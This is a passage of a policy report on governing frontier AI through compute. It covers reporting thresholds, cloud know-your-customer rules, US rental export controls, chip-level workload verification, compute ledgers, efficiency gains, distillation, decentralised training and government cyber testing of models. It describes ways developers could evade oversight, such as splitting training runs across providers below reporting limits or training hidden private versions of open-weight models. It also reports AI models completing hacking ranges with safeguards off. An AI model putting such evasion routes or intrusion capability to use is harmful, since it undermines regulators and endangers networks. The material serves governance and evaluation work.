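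The EU's duty has the widest reach because it depends on where a developer offers its model, not on where the developer or its chips are. A Chinese company that trains a model in Malaysia and offers it in Germany has to notify the European Commission. If the same company uses the model only internally or offers it only in Asia, it generally doesn't have to.

Each of these laws also relies on developers to count their own compute honestly. A fixed threshold covers a smaller share of capable models as developers learn to train them with less compute.

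### What cloud providers know

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has a second set of records that an office can use to check the developer's report. At 40% of the chips' top speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. The true efficiency might be from 30% to 50%, so a bill for 70 million hours would imply a total between about 0.75 × 10²⁶ and 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This estimate is accurate enough to expose a developer that reported half of its real total, but not to determine whether a borderline run crossed a threshold. The office would also need some reason to think that the hours on the bill went into one run.

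In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed four roles for cloud providers in AI regulation:

- As securers, they would protect models and the hardware that runs them against theft and attack.
- As record keepers, they would store information about their largest customers for the government to consult.
- As verifiers, they would check what customers told them about their identity and their work.
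- As enforcers, they would restrict or end service to customers who broke the rules.

Heim, Fist and colleagues argued that providers could learn much about who uses their compute and for what from information they already collect, such as billing data and the number of chips each account uses, without reading anyone's code or data. The pattern of use often helps distinguish training from inference. A training run tends to keep a large block of chips busy for weeks, while inference usually rises and falls with users' working day.

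A provider knows only its own part of a customer's business. None of OpenAI's suppliers can work out OpenAI's total compute use from their own accounts, but a monitoring office with access to all of those accounts could add up the figures. The American government is in the best position to do this because most of the large providers are American.

The US government has tried to require some of the necessary records. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud companies and their foreign resellers. They would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The department had not finalized the rule when Biden left office a year later.

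Congress also considered whether export controls could cover rented chips at all. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over remote access to controlled technology. The House passed it in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

### Chinese developers and rented chips

Chinese developers' rental of compute overseas is a good test of customer checks, because the United States had a strong interest in knowing about it and the companies involved were often in third countries. According to an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the practice was lawful because BIS had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export rules.

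Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that in August 2026 the American government was still working out how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. The review came after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, which drew attention to the gap in the export rules.

According to Morales (2026), ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips in a Norwegian data centre run by Nscale, a British cloud company. Nscale's customer was Spring, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance that provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. The deal came to light through Nscale's filings for an American stock market listing, although these did not mention ByteDance directly. A supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

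A B200 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so 2,000 of them amount to roughly 4,500 H100-equivalents. This is about 0.3% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and far too little for a frontier training run of reasonable length. The case is more useful as an example of how little an official may learn from a customer's name. A know-your-customer check that covered only the company on the contract would have recorded a Singaporean customer, because finding ByteDance required looking up who owned Spring.

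When the cloud provider is also in China, the United States cannot easily make it hand over its customer records, so an American office would have to rely on leaks or intelligence. In November 2026, for example, Bloomberg reported on leaked documents that appeared to show Moonshot renting 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, which the United States does not allow into China. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, notes that Moonshot disputes the documents.

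Nobody can estimate the total from a handful of such cases. Journalists are more likely to hear about rentals that involve a listed company, a leaked contract or a criminal investigation, and the cases they miss could be larger.

### The American rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the United States began using its chip controls to restrict compute rentals to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the supplier knows that the site will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The parent-company provision would cover a subsidiary such as Spring.

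Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 working in the 8-bit format this gives:

1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. ByteDance's chips in Norway would have exceeded it about six times over. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years on 760 H100s, so the rule covers rentals far smaller than a frontier developer would need. It also counts data centres together if they operate as a linked whole.

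If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after the original sale, the rule requires its owner or operator to get a licence, even if they had no part in the export. Sites that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or risk losing access to future chips. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals open to challenge.

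The duty to investigate customers is the most important part for a monitoring office. Data centres and chip exporters must establish whether a customer has direct or indirect owners in the listed countries. This amounts to a know-your-customer requirement for cloud companies around the world, which the United States can impose because they need American chips. But an operator that finds no Chinese customers, or too few to reach the threshold, has no reason to apply for a licence. BIS would then learn nothing about the operator's other customers unless it asked.

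The rule also leaves out most of the world's AI compute. It applies to exports and later transfers abroad, so it appears not to cover a data centre in the United States that bought its chips domestically. The know-your-customer rule proposed in 2024 would have covered American cloud companies, including their domestic sites. Currently, a data centre in Johor may have to check a Chinese customer more thoroughly than one in Virginia does.

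BIS considers commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that users see, less of a threat to national security. An exemption for these systems creates a harder problem because a provider that relies on it has to know what its customer's chips are doing as well as who the customer is. ByteDance, for example, needs compute for TikTok's recommendations and also develops language models. Both can run on the same chips, so ownership records would not show which one the chips were being used for.

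The restrictions seem to have affected the rental market quickly. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that even before the rule, Nvidia had told its cloud partners to meet a 51% quota of non-Chinese business. By 25 November, rental prices for B300 chips were falling, and the chief executive of Liquid Compute said that Asian data centres were looking for customers in the United States, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). This suggests that Chinese companies had been renting a good deal of the region's capacity, but prices can fall for other reasons, and the fall doesn't show how many chips those companies had been using.

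Customer checks also don't reveal whose models are running. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026) points out that American-owned data centres rent capacity to companies that offer Chinese open-weight models to the public. At least 16 companies with headquarters outside China, including Amazon, offered DeepSeek's latest model. A provider that checked these customers would correctly record them as American or European businesses. Those records would help an office that wants to know who controls the chips, but an office that wants to measure the spread of Chinese models would need other data.

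### Checking what the chips computed

The recommender exemption shows why it would help to check a customer's description of its work. Workload verification aims to do this by technical means. The best-known scheme comes from Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. It combines automatic records on the chips with later spot checks:

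1. From time to time, each chip records a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's parameters. The same parameters always give the same code, but nobody can work back from the code to the parameters.
2. The developer keeps a full account of each training run, including the code, the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way.
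3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask the developer which training run each one came from.
4. To check the answer, they repeat a few short stretches of the run. They start from one saved copy of the model, apply the data that the developer says came next, and see whether they get the next saved copy.

Inspectors have to allow for small differences in step 4, because chips can round numbers slightly differently. If the stretches match, the office can accept the developer's account and calculate how much compute the run used. A fingerprint that matches none of the declared runs suggests an undeclared run.

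The spot checks can be quite economical. Suppose that a country has a million H100s and that a developer uses 100,000 of them for a month on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. One chip in ten took part, so an inspector who read 44 chips at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them:

1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.99

The same run could take a year on about 8,000 chips. Inspectors would then have to read the records of about 570 chips for the same chance, which is still a small fraction of a million. They need a complete list of chips to choose from, so the scheme depends on a chip registry. It also needs chips that can keep such records securely, and a place to repeat the training where the developer does not fear for its secrets.

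### Which checks are ready

Shavit's scheme needs equipment and arrangements that are mostly not in place. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examined it and other methods by imagining the United States and China checking each other's compliance with a treaty. This is a demanding test because each side would have to expect the other to cheat with the resources of a state.

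Under one proposal, a data centre would keep a register of what its chips did and let inspectors verify as much of it as possible. Inspectors could rule out a forbidden training run if the unverified chip-hours were too few to complete it. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million, so inspectors would have to verify more than 90% of the site's work to rule out a run of that size. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use nearly all of the month's chip-hours, so they would have to verify only a few per cent to rule it out.

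One way to verify declared work is to repeat part of it, but this requires a data centre that both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They also doubt that inspectors could reliably classify the work from outside signs such as power consumption, though temporary access to the code would help by providing known examples. Heim, Fist and colleagues are more hopeful about classifying work from the patterns that cloud companies can observe, but they mostly consider commercial customers, and a training run is much easier to recognise when nobody is trying to disguise it.

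Scher and Thiergart find it more promising to limit the connections between groups of chips. During training, the chips must repeatedly exchange corrections to the whole model. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of corrections in 16-bit format takes up about 2 terabytes, while the text that goes in and out during inference is tiny by comparison. If a group of 128 chips had fast internal connections but could exchange only one megabyte per second with the outside, it could still answer many questions, but sending one set of corrections to another group would take 23 days. The method could probably work with minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access but would not need to see any code. Its long-term value is less certain, because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication.

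Another option is a secure processor attached to each AI chip, which could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the work its owner had declared. Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that one version could probably be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips. On that estimate, if serious work began only now, the device would probably be ready by late 2028, and installing it would take more time. Scher and Thiergart expected the great majority of the methods they reviewed to need years of research.

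Later work does not suggest that the position has changed much. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues described six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They found that most of the technology still had to be built or tested against attacks. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher listed 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with a ban on certain research, some of which are not ready for use. Five of the 28 concern the use of declared chips.

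Most of the methods that governments could use soon are old. Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips, install cameras to check that none are removed, and interview staff. Governments can also protect or reward whistleblowers. Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and that the American whistleblower programme for financial offences has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A resident inspector at an AI company could ask what a run was for and compare the answer with the code, the electricity bill and what the engineers say. This takes trained people and a legal right of entry, but no new hardware. The host government can grant that right most easily, and for most of the world's AI compute that is the United States.

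### Dean and Larsen's compute ledger

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Dean and Larsen, two of the researchers behind the forecast *AI 2027*, suggest that every AI company keep a ledger of all the compute it uses. The ledgers are meant to provide useful figures without waiting for new chips, and to make it possible to verify a slowdown in which companies use less of their compute to improve AI and more for other things, such as serving customers.

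Each entry in the ledger would record the number of chip-hours, the type of chip and the period. The other fields depend on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Who is recorded | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| R&D | The owner of the job | Code and datasets; the agent that started the job; any further jobs and AI agents that it started |
| Inference for customers | The customer's access key or login | Model; amount of text; transcript, if the company may keep it; whether the results feed into training |
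| Inference inside the company | The access key | The same fields, plus any research jobs that it started |
| Monitoring of other work | The owner of the job | Model; amount of text; transcript, if the company may keep it; the work being monitored |

The company would convert the chip-hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. It would then use AI and human reviewers to separate "capabilities" work from the rest. Capabilities work includes training stronger models, running experiments to improve algorithms, generating training data, and using AI internally for any of these. Research that improves both capabilities and safety counts as capabilities work. The company would also estimate how much of its compute was idle.

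The company would publish the result regularly, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its estimated error and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as non-capabilities work. An outside auditor would check the disclosure. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company devotes 66% of its compute to capabilities work when there is no slowdown, including 2% for customer conversations that it later uses in training. During a slowdown, capabilities work drops to 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

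Dean and Larsen say the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that additional audit measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. The ledger's general weakness is that it begins with a company's own records and requires difficult judgements about which research improves capabilities.

If the 6% error is a share of a company's total compute, an auditor could easily tell a capabilities share of 66% from one of 20%. But 6% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would have been about 105,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. The ledger would therefore suit a rule about how companies divide their compute better than a rule about individual training runs just above a legal threshold.

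The disclosure would still be a large improvement on what outsiders know now, since the public evidence on OpenAI supports little more than a rough division of its compute into halves. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies first include it in the risk frameworks they publish under SB 53. They want it moved as soon as possible to financial reports or a dedicated regulation, where false statements would carry real penalties. American developers could add it to their risk frameworks straight away. A Chinese developer with no business in California and no American investors would need a similar requirement from its own government.

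## Recognising capabilities that compute figures miss

Even an accurate record of all the compute a company uses would not show how capable its models are. A developer can do more with the same compute by improving its methods or data, by training on a stronger model's answers, or by starting from a model that someone else has published. It can also divide a large training run among many sites, so that no single site looks big enough to handle it.

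### Better methods and data

Researchers measure training efficiency by the compute it takes to reach a fixed level of capability. If a new method needs only a third as much, a developer that keeps its compute the same gets a model as good as the old method would have produced with three times the compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × actual training compute

Reports to governments cover only the actual compute.

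Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from February 2026, estimates that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about 10-fold a year. This is a best guess for all stages of training combined, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The evidence is poor because many developers don't publish how much compute they use, and the best models soon get nearly everything right on any given benchmark.

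Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The best-known, a 3-fold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is by MIRI, a Berkeley institute that favours halting frontier development. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and tracks those that reached each level of capability with the least compute. The median fall was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 60-fold. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress at only about 1.6-fold a year if training data and model size stay the same.

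Better data explains some of the difference. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. In runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The combined gain is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. The experiment left out companies' secret methods and all training after the first stage, so its result is unsurprisingly well below Epoch AI's.

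The stages of training after pretraining can make a large difference to a model's capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. An office that asked only about pretraining would have recorded the two models as very similar.

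Pretraining loss could be a useful clue, because it normally improves fairly predictably as compute grows. If it improves much faster, the developer has probably found better methods or data, or has under-reported its compute. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for the evaluation group METR that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as in the previous four years. An official who also had the compute figures could check how much of this came from larger training runs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the equivalent curve for Anthropic but pointed out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss would therefore not have shown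 the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

Research into more efficient training also leaves some evidence, though small experiments are hard to detect. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations used in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. That much hardware fits in a single server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such machine in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers have to test them at scale, and those tests should appear in a ledger or a cloud bill. The number of people who can advance the frontier is also small, plausibly thousands or tens of thousands, which makes interviewing them practical. Among other checks, Scher proposes testing models for capability gains that the developer's declared research doesn't explain.

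### How long a threshold lasts

Efficiency gains put a time limit on any compute threshold. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor g each year, a capability that first appeared at 10²⁶ FLOP needs 10²⁶ ÷ gᵗ after t years. It needs 10²⁵ when gᵗ = 10, which gives:

t = ln(10) ÷ ln(g)

| Yearly fall (g) | Where the figure comes from | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
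| 1.6 | Gundlach, with data and model size fixed | 4.9 years |
| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's interval | 3.3 years |
| 3 | Pretraining only, 2012–2023 | 2.1 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year |
| 16 | MIRI's median | 10 months |
| 50 | High end of Epoch AI's interval | 7 months |

California's law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and the EU's sets it at 10²⁵. By Epoch AI's best guess, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train this year will fall below even the EU's threshold in just over a year. A month-long training run would then need about 10,000 H100s and 15 MW, instead of 100,000 H100s and 150 MW. After another year it would need about 1,000 H100s and 1.5 MW, too little for an analyst to spot on a satellite image.

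A government can lower its threshold to keep up, but each cut brings in more developers and smaller sites. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects that governing AI through compute would become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Such a card can perform very roughly 10²¹ FLOP in a year. By the formula, a training requirement of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to that level in five years at g = 10 and in over ten at g = 3, but these estimates extrapolate the trend far beyond the evidence for it.

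The cost of *using* models is falling for partly different reasons. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found a fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year and attributed it to competition, better hardware and more efficient algorithms. Developers also use extra compute in training to make the finished model smaller and cheaper to run. Using 13 as g in the formula would give 11 months, which is close to the answer for g = 10 only by coincidence.

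### Training on a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. This gives the weaker model worked examples of skills that the strong model's developer paid a lot to create.

DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model R1 and several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models. The results below, from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), are for MATH (competition problems) and GPQA (very hard multiple-choice science questions).

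| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for this kind of training. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so for the 32B model:

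6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

One server with eight H100s could do that in about three days. The total compute is less than a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold. This excludes the compute used to train R1 and the original Qwen model, because a developer that starts with both doesn't have to repeat that training.

The table also shows the limits of distillation. The smallest model still does well at mathematics, but its GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI thinks distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, though probably not enough to make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute. Distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than in general use. Their developers probably also need to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning to get good reasoning on many kinds of task.

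The company that runs the stronger model has the clearest evidence of distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its model Claude, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from it, 25 times as much text as the R1 example needed. Accounts that collect text on this scale stand out in billing records. An American office could ask Anthropic for those records, while the Chinese government would have to ask the developers of the distilled models.

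If the stronger model is open-weight, as R1 is, a developer can run it on its own chips, so no outside company has a record of its use. An office can then ask the developer where the training data came from. It can also look for odd phrases or mistakes that the two models share, although these may only mean that both learned from the same web pages.

### Further training of open-weight models

The distilled Qwen models also built on pretraining that Alibaba had already paid for. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can likewise add new skills to it for a small fraction of the model's original cost.

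Estimates collected in Epoch AI's essay suggest that individual techniques applied after pretraining usually improved performance as much as a 5-fold to 30-fold increase in training compute would. For early reasoning models, the gain on benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA was equivalent to roughly 10 times the training compute. With a gain of this size, an open-weight model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could score like a 10²⁶ FLOP model on those tests. The benefit would be smaller if the original developer had already used similar techniques, as most now do.

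An existing model can be trained further without a data centre. The company Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by using reinforcement learning to improve QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. More than 800 machines across the internet generated the answers used in training.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Barnett notes that the leading open-weight models' parameters take up about a terabyte, which fits on an external hard drive, and that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may need only a few to run. A short job on rented chips looks like thousands of others in a cloud company's accounts, so a private version of such a model may leave almost no trace.

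When a model is publicly available, a monitoring office can download it on the day it comes out and try training it further. If a small team can add a worrying skill in a week, officials should assume that others can too. The office can also test the modified versions that people publish.

### Training over many sites

Spreading a training run over many sites affects visibility differently, because it does not reduce the compute the run uses. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes runs that use several clusters from those that rely on contributions from a community.

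Large companies such as Google DeepMind already train models across several clusters. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that outsiders don't know how many sites Google DeepMind used for its first Gemini model or how far apart they were. Companies may do this more often as they run short of electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how companies could build near power plants that each have a few hundred megawatts to spare and use the sites together as one cluster. Sites of that size are still easy to see from above.

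Community projects combine much smaller groups of chips over the internet, where slow connections are the main obstacle. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years to train over typical home connections if the chips exchanged full corrections after every step. Newer methods let each group work alone for up to 500 steps and then send compressed corrections. With these methods, going from one group to eight lowers quality about as much as cutting the compute by a third.

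By the end of 2025, the largest community pretraining runs were INTELLECT-1, Protocol Model 8B and Consilience 40B. Epoch AI puts their compute at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of that used for the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a newer 72-billion-parameter model that performed competitively with models trained in data centres, including some of Meta's older LLaMA models. Its training took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*), and as of May 2026 it was the largest published run to use this family of methods. *Covenant-72B* says the run used substantially more compute than earlier ones, but the top of Epoch AI's range for those runs is slightly higher than Rahman's figure.

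Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the training compute of a frontier model in late 2025. Frontier training compute has been growing 5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If that growth continues, a frontier run at the end of 2026 would use roughly 5,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

Community runs have grown faster, by about 20-fold a year since 2020. If both trends continued, community runs would catch up about five and a half years after the end of 2025. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, because volunteers and small companies are unlikely to gather enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, which simulated proteins, would have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak speed.

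That would be far below the frontier but twice the EU's threshold. If community runs grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, they would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a year and 10²⁶ in less than two. By Epoch AI's figures, Covenant-72B was no larger than the biggest earlier community run, so it doesn't yet show that the growth is continuing.

Community projects are easy to find because they recruit in public and some display their progress online. Anyone, including an official, could contribute chips to Covenant-72B. A run that a company wanted to hide would be harder to find. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares dividing a run among cloud providers, so that each part stays below a reporting limit, to splitting up bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. It warns that frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade. A divided run would still need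 at least as many chips, so Kryś and colleagues think export controls remain relevant. Rahman expects chip registries and whistleblowers to work better than monitoring internet traffic.

### Are thresholds still useful?

Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is a poor way to identify dangerous models. Some dangerous models will fall below it, and some harmless ones will be above it. Efficient training and distillation both support her objection.

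Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk but defend it as a first filter. A government can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. It can use the estimate to choose which models to examine closely, then base each developer's duties on the results.

Recent releases support Hooker's view on ranking models. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, which came out a month earlier and used around five times as much compute. An official who ranked these models by compute alone would have put them in the wrong order.

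Compute thresholds have a mixed record of flagging models with new capabilities. OpenAI previewed o1, the first of the current reasoning models, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, which came close to it on some benchmarks, in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and speculatively puts o1 at 4 × 10²⁵. On these figures, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would have caught o1 but missed R1 had it been in force, and California's higher threshold would have missed both. A threshold can therefore alert a government to a new kind of model but miss similar models from other developers.

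*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why large developers tend to reach new capabilities first. A more efficient method lets a developer with little compute match the previous year's frontier models, but it also lets the developer with the most compute advance beyond the current frontier. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, should therefore still appear first where compute is most concentrated, usually in the hubs.

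Some methods help large developers more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the run. One was the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In small experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The figures for large runs are much less certain, because they are extrapolations up to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that went no higher than 10¹⁸.

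The releases of 2026 mostly fit the argument. In September the top three models on Epoch AI's capabilities index were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (166 points), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (164) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (162). Both companies are among the largest users of compute. But compute is not enough by itself, since Meta's AI lab had nearly a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and no model in the top three. DeepSeek invented some widely noticed training techniques with much less compute, and larger companies can copy them.

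A monitoring office can treat the large developers' lead as a warning period. The threshold formula suggests that a developer with a tenth of the compute needs about a year to match them, but R1 came only four months after the preview of o1. A single pair of models is weak evidence of a general rate. GPT-5's 5-fold saving over Grok 4 in one month would, if it continued, imply an absurd 244-million-fold gain over a year. But R1 did follow within four months, so officials who find a dangerous capability in a hub should prepare for the possibility that a developer below the threshold will have it within months.

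## Testing models built at home and abroad

Compute figures can help a monitoring office decide which models to examine, but learning what a model can do requires testing it. Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests models. Britain founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. By its own count, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years, looking at risks that included hacking, chemistry and biology. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

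### From a risk to a score

To test for a harm that the government is worried about, such as an AI system breaking into company networks, the institute sets tasks with results it can check. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of hacking task. Narrow tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. Their difficulty varies from tasks that suit a data analyst with little security knowledge to tasks that suit a specialist with more than ten years' experience. The other kind, a cyber range, is a simulated network that the model must attack from start to finish. A model may lose track of the plan during such an attack even if it can complete each step separately. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

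The testers then try to get the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. They give it software for running commands, a budget of tokens and a suitable prompt. Small choices can change the score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese open-weight model, reports that mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt the developer had supplied. Refusals can also lower scores, because a model that refuses a task gets the same mark as one that can't do it. For capability tests, CAISI therefore used versions of the American models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

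To interpret a score, testers have to compare it with something, usually the time a person would need or the results of earlier models. They also have to repeat each test, since a model may succeed at one attempt and fail at the next. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is wide, from 7% to 65%.

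### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. In The Last Ones, the builders had deliberately left a route for the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the new range had stronger security and no planted route, so a model could get in only through a weakness the builders had overlooked. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

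AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. It had access to a pre-release version of the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra, from 10 to 13 November.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Headlines reported the best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Some coverage compared the five hours with the five months it took to build the network, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this doesn't compare an AI attacker with a human one.

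Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence about how the model performs on this particular network. A model with a true success rate below 73% would succeed twelve times in a row less than one time in 40. But more runs would not show how the model would do against a different company. Zero Energy had automated security controls but nobody watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether the model would avoid detection. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but their starting position was much like that of an attacker who already has a foothold. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that start with a foothold.

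Other conditions may have made the task harder. The models had no internet access, and the network had no cloud systems or real users, which would have offered more ways in. AISI describes the results as a lower bound on what the models can do, and notes that even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

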